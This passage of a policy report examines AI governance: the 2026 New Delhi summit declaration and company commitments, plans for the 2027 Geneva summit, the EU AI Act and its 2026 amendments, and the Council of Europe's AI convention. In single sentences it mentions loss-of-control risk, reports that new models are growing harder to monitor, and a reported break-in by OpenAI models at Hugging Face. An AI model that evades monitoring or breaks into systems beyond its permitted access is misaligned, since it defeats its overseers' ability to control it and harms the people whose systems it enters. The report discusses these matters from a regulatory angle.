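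Under the efficiency pillar, the endorsers recognised that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us" towards resilient and efficient systems, which is firmer wording than taking note of them. India has signed those principles, and its plans to build data centres will test its commitment to them. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water a year by 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025, in a country where almost 600 million people already face high to extreme water stress. They argue that India should attach binding sustainability conditions to new data centres, which it has not done.

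In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, Research ICT Africa, a think tank in the region the summit was supposed to help, called the governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin", with little on how countries would fill gaps in infrastructure, computing power or capital. At the summit, António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, called for a global fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, but the declaration does not mention it.

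### What the declaration contains on safety

The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the declaration. The pillar on secure and trusted AI comes closest to these topics. In it, the endorsers described "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as the basis for public trust and for AI's benefits. They added that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but did not explain what those aspects are. They also recognised the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

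The declaration therefore does not name catastrophic risk or assign anyone a duty to reduce it. "Trustworthy and robust" is as general as the wording of the Global Digital Compact, and "security" suggests protection against misuse more than against loss of control.

Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four summit texts and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The count is a crude measure, since the Paris statement still used the word "safety" but had already dropped catastrophic harm. Name changes within the Indian process are better evidence that somebody chose to avoid the word. The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tools for testing AI in the Global South. In the declaration, the heading is "Secure and Trusted AI", and what seems to be the same project is called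 the "Trusted AI Commons".

Diplomats had made that change before the leaders arrived. A revised draft dated 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text almost word for word. Editors later corrected two phrases, added a comma, removed a blank left for the number of countries, and replaced the placeholders at the end with names. The safety passage is identical, so if governments argued about it, they had finished by 10 February, nine days before the declaration's official date.

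The endorsers of the New Delhi text did not mention bias, discrimination, privacy or disinformation, or use the word "rights". After Paris, some scholars had defended the wider agenda by arguing that present harms deserve more attention than a hypothetical disaster, but that defence does not fit a text that leaves these harms out. The only drawback of AI that the endorsers acknowledged in plain terms is its growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources. Research ICT Africa thinks safety debates focus too much on frontier risks, and wants them to cover AI-enabled hate, discrimination and damage to elections. The text covers neither these concerns nor loss of control.

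Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that participants in New Delhi did discuss child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, "with greater urgency than ever" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, *Fortune*). IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the organisers' list of documents, includes one on AI and child safety. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere also launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which plans safety research suited to developing countries. These may prove useful, but they carry less weight than a text that governments have endorsed.

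### Who endorsed it, and why the rivals could

On 21 February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91. Colombia joined later, and the ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency that finances rural projects. Singh and colleagues, writing on 30 April, gave 92 countries plus the two organisations, which appears to count the organisations twice.

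Russia endorsed the declaration, although it had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The list of endorsers is long but includes only twelve African countries, which is few for a text about development. South Africa, Nigeria and the African Union did not endorse it, although the African Union Commission had signed in Paris.

The most notable endorsers are the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. The New Delhi declaration omits the words "multilateral", "inclusive", "diversity" and "environment", which American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. It also omits "governance" and "regulation". It calls for international cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty", and the Charter likewise refers to respect for national laws. The United States could therefore endorse both texts without conceding anything to foreign regulators.

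The American delegation made clear that its signature did not mean its position had changed. In his speech, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI. He urged countries to build their own capabilities on top of American technology, which he described as "real AI sovereignty". Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, defined sovereignty more strictly, arguing that every government, hospital and public institution that runs AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". By Mensch's standard, a country that accepts the American offer is sovereign only as long as its supplier and the supplier's government are willing to keep the technology available.

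Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its complaint that the Paris statement said too little about global governance and national security. The New Delhi text has a few sentences on security, which may have helped, but it has even less on governance. This lends some support to the suspicion Tasioulas and colleagues voiced after Paris that Britain mainly wanted to stay close to Washington. Britain's position changed when the American one did, but two summits are too few to establish a pattern.

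Endorsing the declaration was a smaller change for China, which had already endorsed the texts from Bletchley and Paris. It had little reason to refuse a declaration about access and national sovereignty that placed no duties on its companies. China endorsed the text even though India had just moved closer to the United States. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on minerals, chips and AI infrastructure that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains.

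Singh and colleagues take the breadth of support as proof that a country of the Global South can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology. India did set the terms, and it kept the United States and China in the same process when they might have left. But the agreement was broad because the text required so little. The Asia Group, taking a more favourable view, credits the non-binding wording with lowering the barriers to taking part.

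### What the companies promised

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories, and the Asia Group names eleven of them. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed the Seoul commitments. The other four, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket, are Indian developers.

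The companies promised to publish anonymous, aggregated statistics on how people use their systems, to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve the testing of AI in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect. In *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, Kumar (2026) adds that the companies will work together to develop flexible tools and benchmarks (standard tests) for this purpose.

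The table sets these promises beside the ones from Seoul.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Use of AI in the economy, and performance across languages and cultures |
| To publish | A safety framework with risk thresholds | Combined statistics on usage |
| To test | Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them | Performance in neglected languages and settings |
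| Condition for stopping | Risk that the company cannot keep below its threshold | None |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | The next summit, for the usage statistics |
| Reporting | Public updates, with sensitive details for trusted bodies | Existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework |

The Hiroshima framework, which grew out of talks among the G7 countries, is a voluntary scheme for AI developers to describe their practices publicly.

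The stated purpose of the multilingual testing promised in New Delhi is to make models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets. Such testing could also improve safety if companies used it to look for safeguards that work less well in languages such as Tamil or Hausa than in English. But no company promised to look for dangerous capabilities or to hold back a model because of them, so *Fortune*'s heading for its account of the promises, "a pair of safety commitments", overstates their focus on safety.

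The new commitments do not formally replace the Seoul ones. They should also be easier to keep. Publishing usage figures requires little of a company, and better performance in Indian languages helps it sell to Indians. Governments could learn a good deal from the figures, particularly governments with no other way to see how AI is spreading through their economies. But each company will decide what to include, and governments will have no independent data to check the figures against.

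Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told *Fortune* it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would start a process leading to binding international agreements. The commitments made at the Seoul summit give limited grounds for that hope, because several companies later weakened the most important one.

### The investment pledges

The largest figures in New Delhi were pledges of business investment. Vaishnaw said that India expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years, and The Asia Group put the commitments that officials confirmed above $250 billion. Two Indian conglomerates account for most of these totals. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. On those timetables, only part of their combined $210 billion could arrive within the two years Vaishnaw mentioned.

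Some of the money had been announced before. Microsoft restated its plan to spend $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, including $17.5 billion it had committed to India in 2025, and Google restated its $15 billion plan for an AI hub in the city of Visakhapatnam. New announcements included a $600 million equity investment in the Indian cloud company Neysa from a group led by the American investment firm Blackstone. OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of a new data-centre business at Tata Consultancy Services, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity.

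Most of these projects are in India. They may narrow the gap between India and the leading AI powers, but they do little for Bolivia or Mozambique, which endorsed the same declaration.

The longest pledges run into the 2030s, and it is too early to judge them. Some smaller results came quickly. Anthropic opened its office in Bengaluru, the organisers published the Charter and the working groups' other documents, and the Impact Commons had its first entries by April. India's government aims to have 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, by the end of 2026. In February the government had just over 38,000 in its subsidised national facility, according to its press office, PIB, and it announced the purchase of 20,000 more. That would bring the total to about 58,000, so reaching the target depends on further purchases or on chips outside that facility.

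### Geneva, June 2027

The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit. It will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the city's exhibition centre. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates would host the following summit in 2028.

The Swiss Federal Council set the direction in August 2026 in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities, AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The first continues India's agenda. The second brings back the word "safe" but applies it to the use of AI, while many of the decisions that matter for catastrophic risk come earlier, when a company trains a model and decides whether to release it. The published priorities do not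 mention frontier models or loss of control. They leave room for both, since *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, describes the framework as open enough to accommodate new developments.

Human rights have become less prominent in the plans. When the Swiss Federal Council first proposed a summit in June 2025, it wanted to highlight international law and fundamental rights, but neither appears in the two priorities of August 2026. Human rights remain part of Swiss diplomacy, however. In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the summit, spoke in Geneva for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. He said that AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights, and named arbitrary surveillance and disinformation as threats. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA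 à Genève* (2026), he also said that Switzerland would use the summit to press for everyone, including developing countries, to take part in AI.

Rösti's department, which covers the environment, transport, energy and communications, leads the preparations with the departments for foreign affairs and for economic affairs, education and research. Fabiola Gianotti, who was director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, coordinates the work as the government's delegate. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It has ruled that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. In Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), Rösti appears confident that the summit will succeed despite a rather small budget.

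Preparatory meetings have begun under the label "Road to Geneva" and are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. A meeting in Lausanne in September 2026 dealt with AI sovereignty, security and governance (ICTjournal, *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider has promised to build on all four earlier summits and to help communities with fewer resources find their way among the many existing forums (Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Such help would be useful to a small foreign ministry, but it leaves open what governments will be asked to sign.

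Before Gianotti's appointment, Singh and colleagues made the more ambitious suggestion that Switzerland open talks on an institution modelled on CERN. It would audit AI models independently, so that developing countries would not have to rely on tests by the developers or by a few rich states. They concede that the leading AI powers have little interest in a global watchdog. A shared laboratory might meet less resistance, because it could publish findings without giving orders. It would still need access to the models, which Britain's institute has struggled to get despite its far closer ties to the American companies.

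## The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets public authorities inspect AI developers, order them to change or withdraw a product, and fine them, whereas governments at the summits left AI companies to judge their own conduct. The Act is a regulation, a kind of EU law that binds people and companies in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to adopt it. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates, and the EU postponed many of them in July 2026.

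The Act is the best-known example of rights-based regulation. The EU adopted it to harmonise rules across the single market, and it aims to promote wider use of AI as well as to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a legal study, argues that the duties on makers of high-risk systems mainly serve the market by letting AI products circulate freely. Much of the Act does resemble product-safety law, in which a manufacturer tests and documents a product before selling it.

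The Act places most duties on either providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work, as a bank does when it scores loan applicants with AI.

### Bans, high-risk systems and transparency

Article 5 originally banned eight practices. It prohibits using AI to manipulate people, or to exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans social scoring, predicting crimes from personality profiles alone, indiscriminate scraping of faces for recognition databases, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion. The eighth ban, on live facial recognition by police in public places, has exceptions, such as searches for missing people.

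Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these bans if the system is meant to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from the system and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce such material.

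The Act allows high-risk systems, subject to conditions. Some are safety components of products that already need an outside safety check, such as certain medical devices. Others are used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can claim an exemption for a system in one of these areas by arguing that it poses no significant risk, perhaps because it only sorts files, unless the system profiles people.

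Article 50 sets transparency duties for a wider range of systems. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. For example, a shop whose cameras read customers' emotions to choose advertisements must put up a notice saying so, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

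The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the duty most clearly designed around the people a system affects. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the text. Before using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. So must companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. They must report the results to the national authority. Most private employers are exempt. Article 99 sets EU-wide maximum fines for many breaches but none for skipping this assessment, though member states can set their own penalties.

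### Fines and enforcement

The dates in the table reflect the 2026 amendments. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that enforces the Act.

| Rules | Where in the Act | Apply from | Main enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Article 5 | 2 February 2025; the two new bans from 2 December 2026 | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
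| High-risk uses | Article 6(2), Annex III | 2 December 2027 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Article 6(1), Annex I | 2 August 2028 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency | Article 50 | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems from 2 December 2026 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | Articles 53 to 55 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |

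The limit for providers of general-purpose models, whatever their size, is the higher of the two figures. The limit for the other fines in the table is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small companies. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore pay up to €3.5 billion for a banned practice but only €1.5 billion for ignoring the risk that its model might help someone build a weapon. Lawmakers reserved the highest penalty for practices they considered incompatible with fundamental rights.

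The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office some of the national authorities' work. It now supervises most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. In these cases its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. *EU AI Act penalties enforcement* adds that the office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply.

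### Example: a hiring tool sold in France

Article 2 of the AI Act, in the amended text published as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established. A Canadian retailer that sells a French supermarket chain a program for ranking job applicants by their personal characteristics would therefore be a provider under the Act. The program would be high-risk because recruitment is one of the employment uses in Annex III and ranking applicants this way counts as profiling.

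From 2 December 2027, the Canadian company must manage the tool's risks throughout its life, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also appoint a representative in the EU. It then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and registers the tool in an EU database. No outside body has to approve the tool, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can require an external assessment. After the sale, the company must monitor the tool and report serious incidents to the French authorities, normally within 15 days.

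The supermarket chain, as deployer, has to follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. The chain does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but a French town hall using the same tool would have to.

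A few rules apply already. If the tool judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, it would break the ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Commission interprets as covering recruitment. If it interviewed them through a chatbot, they would have to know they were talking to a machine. EU data protection law applies too.

If a company lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk AI system in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Its private customers are also exempt, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many tools will probably lose the exemption because companies update software often. Even so, the exemption gives companies a reason to sell early and avoid major redesigns, including some that would make their tools fairer.

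### The Digital Omnibus

These dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the Act. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, six days before the Annex III duties were due to start. The regulation postponed those duties by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

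The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late, as were the guidance, the national authorities and the bodies that carry out external assessments. It warned in its proposal that starting on time would raise costs and slow innovation. The Parliament and Council accepted this reasoning and maintained that the changes did not reduce the level of protection.

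In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions objected to the Commission's plans, which covered data protection as well as AI. Their open letter warned of the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. One of their complaints about the AI proposals was that providers would no longer have to register a decision that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk. This change would have made it hard for anyone outside the company to notice a self-serving exemption. The Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement but shortened the form.

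Other protections became weaker. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Machinery moved out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. More companies are allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. This could help the people whom a biased system would harm, but it also exposes more of their data.

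The Commission was right that much of what was needed to apply the Act was missing. 高 cites a European Parliament briefing that found only eight member states had notified their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. But the consequences fall on people who apply for jobs, loans or benefits, not on the governments responsible for the delay. These applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection. Because systems already on sale keep their exemption, the postponement also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. The two new bans do strengthen rights, but they protect different people from a different harm.

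### The rules on systemic risk

The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. These can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Providers must document how they trained and tested each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk, according to *Article 53* in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act.

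The legal definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them. These risks must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is broader than catastrophic risk, since a model that discriminated on a large scale could qualify. The preamble is more specific, mentioning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and repeating the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control". The phrase was not binding at the summit but is now in the text of a law, although a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duties itself.

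A model falls under the systemic-risk rules if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform. *Article 51* also allows the European Commission to designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and to change the threshold as technology advances. Computing power is easy to estimate before a model is tested, but it is an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so the power to designate models below the threshold will matter more.

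A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to prove this, and the Commission decides. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument must concern the model's capabilities.

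Article 55 gives the provider four further duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

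### The Code of Practice

Those four duties take up less than a page, and a company could interpret them in many ways. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting them. Independent experts drafted it, including Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

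The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, where a model makes it easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, where a model enables sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**, where a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or of people in powerful positions.

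The first three clearly include catastrophic outcomes. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose, including risks to fundamental rights.

The procedure resembles the voluntary promises companies made at Seoul, but adds a regulator. A signatory writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office within five business days of adopting it. It defines tiers of severity for each risk and decides in advance which are acceptable. It then tests the model, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and compares the results with those tiers, leaving a safety margin. It may proceed with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. By the time of release, it must normally give the AI Office a model report that explains the tests, the results and the reasons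 for going ahead.

The Code also defines "without undue delay" in days. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, within ten days for a death, and within 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

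Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying with the mandatory duties in Article 55. The Omnibus confirms that a code of practice does not create a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office can still find a signatory in breach. By August 2025 most large American developers had signed, along with France's Mistral AI. Meta had refused, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and none of the large Chinese developers had signed.

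As in the Seoul commitments, a signatory sets its own tiers and judges its own results, but here the AI Office sees the reasoning and can challenge it. How much protection this provides depends on whether the office has enough expertise to recognise a bad argument.

### Example: a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations

An American company plans to train a model with 250 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, so training would take about 6 × 250 billion × 20 trillion, or 3 × 10^25, operations, three times the threshold of 10^25. If the company intends to release the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. Because it has to reserve computing power in advance, it could know this before training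 begins.

Before releasing the model in the EU, the company must appoint a representative there and carry out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Publishing the weights under an open-source licence would not exempt it. If it has signed the Code, it follows the steps described above. Otherwise, it needs its own evidence that it has assessed and reduced the risks. The Act has no licensing system for models, so the company does not need the Commission's permission to release the model, and the AI Office may have little time to study the model report before the public starts using the model.

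Afterwards, the office can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and require the company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. If the company had released the model before 2 August 2025, it would have had until 2 August 2027 to comply.

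The same company could train an equally powerful model and never offer it in Europe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines placing a model on the market broadly, to include providing access through an online interface and internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model used only for research inside an American laboratory would probably still fall outside the Act, although an accident with it could affect Europeans.

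### Enforcement so far

Three sets of rules are enforceable in December 2026: the bans, the transparency duties and the chapter on general-purpose models. The bans have led to little visible enforcement. A year after they began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. This was partly because the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, and member states were still naming the authorities responsible.

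The AI Office has moved faster on general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, and for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, had complained that the EU learned of one such incident, a break-in by OpenAI models at the AI platform Hugging Face, from a company blog post.

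Staffing constrains the office, whose evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus entitles the office to "adequate resources" without giving a figure. In an open letter, which Uuk also describes, several safety organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used.

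### Influence outside the EU

The EU's rules may spread abroad through the "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies find it simpler to follow them everywhere than only in Europe. This is most likely for the systemic-risk rules, because training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive. A company that tests its model for biological risks to satisfy the AI Office has therefore also tested the model it sells in Brazil or Kenya. The high-risk duties are easier to confine to Europe, since the Canadian retailer could give explanations only to its French applicants. Companies can also keep a product out of the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models from Europe because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable.

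South Korea's AI Basic Act is the closest comparison among other governments' laws now in force. Parliament passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it sets special duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and loan decisions, requires labels on AI-generated content, covers foreign companies and makes large ones appoint a local representative. It also uses a computing threshold for safety duties, but sets it at 10^26 operations, so the American model in the example above would fall below it.

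South Korea did not copy the AI Act's list of banned practices, and much of its law promotes the industry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which a large developer could treat as a minor expense, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any fines. Korean lawmakers had been working on their own bills for years, so the similarities do not prove that they took their ideas from Brussels, but they knew the European text and chose a much lighter version.

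Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is closer to the European model. The version the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 bans uses with "excessive" risk, regulates high-risk ones and requires impact assessments. It gives people the right to an explanation of a decision and the right to contest it, and allows fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of a company's turnover in Brazil. Unlike the AI Act, it also requires developers to pay for copyrighted works they use in training. The bill then needed the approval of the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025. Opponents of such bills can point out that the EU itself found its high-risk rules too difficult to apply on time.

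The EU also renewed its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of the United States Congress in November 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Uuk. Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with the new Congress but expected it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU was raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because AI incidents often cross borders.

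## The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. It places duties on governments, which choose how to control AI in their own countries, whereas the EU's AI Act places duties directly on companies. The convention had 21 signatories by the end of June 2026 but was not yet in force.

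### The negotiations

In 2019 the Committee of Ministers, made up of the foreign ministers of the Council's member states, ordered a study of whether AI needed a new legal framework. The study, published in December 2020, compared two kinds of treaty. An ordinary convention would give states specific duties and people specific rights, while a framework convention would set out broad principles and let each state decide how to apply them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports the study's three arguments for a framework convention: detailed rules might be premature, rigid rules might hold back innovation, and more states would agree to join.

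Eleven non-member states took part in the talks: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. The EU also negotiated, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers, according to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty. But a drafting group worked on the contentious points behind closed doors, and Stoyanova cites reports that the United States had insisted on keeping non-governmental organisations out of the drafting. The chair was Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador now involved in the Geneva summit. He defended the secrecy, arguing that delegates need to be able to take positions without the public learning who said what.

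The published drafts show how the text became weaker. The first, from June 2022, covered both public and private users of AI. It also gave people the right to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision, and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. In July 2023 the negotiators removed the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights. They kept the right to know about the AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. The final version only requires governments to "seek to ensure", as appropriate, that people are told they are dealing with an AI system, and it omits the option of dealing with a human.

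### What governments must do

The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) has 36 articles. It aims to make governments apply existing human rights to AI, from a system's design to its retirement, and creates no new rights. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that protect human dignity, equality, privacy and democratic processes, make AI systems transparent, and ensure that someone is accountable for the harm they cause. The word "maintain" gives governments a good deal of freedom, because a government that considers its existing discrimination and data protection laws sufficient need not pass new ones. Each party must also have an independent body, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance.

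The articles on remedies apply to systems that could significantly affect human rights. If Norway ratified the convention and a Norwegian town used AI to help decide who receives housing benefit, Norway would have to make sure that the town documented how it used the system, and that a family refused the benefit could get enough information to contest the decision and could complain to an authority. However, each state decides which effects count as significant, and it owes remedies only as far as its other international obligations require them and its own legal system allows. The family would therefore probably rely on Norwegian law in any dispute with the town.

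Article 16 requires every party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must reflect how severe and likely the harm is, and must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use and after any significant change. Unlike the AI Act, the convention does not list high-risk uses. Stoyanova argues that this makes the obligations more abstract but not weaker. That may be right legally, but an abstract duty also makes it harder to prove that a government has done too little.

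The same article requires each party to assess whether it needs "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even for those uses, the party may choose a milder measure than a ban. A government that saw nothing wrong with scoring its citizens' social behaviour, which the AI Act prohibits, could comply without banning it.

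Once the convention is in force, representatives of the parties will meet as the Conference of the Parties, with no fixed timetable. Every party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors. The conference can recommend how to interpret the text, propose amendments and help to settle disputes, but it cannot bind a party or impose a penalty.

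The European Court of Human Rights may provide stronger enforcement. The court already uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova expects the AI convention's principles to help the court develop standards for AI. Its judgments bind the Council's member states, but not Canada, Japan or the United States.

### The choice over private companies

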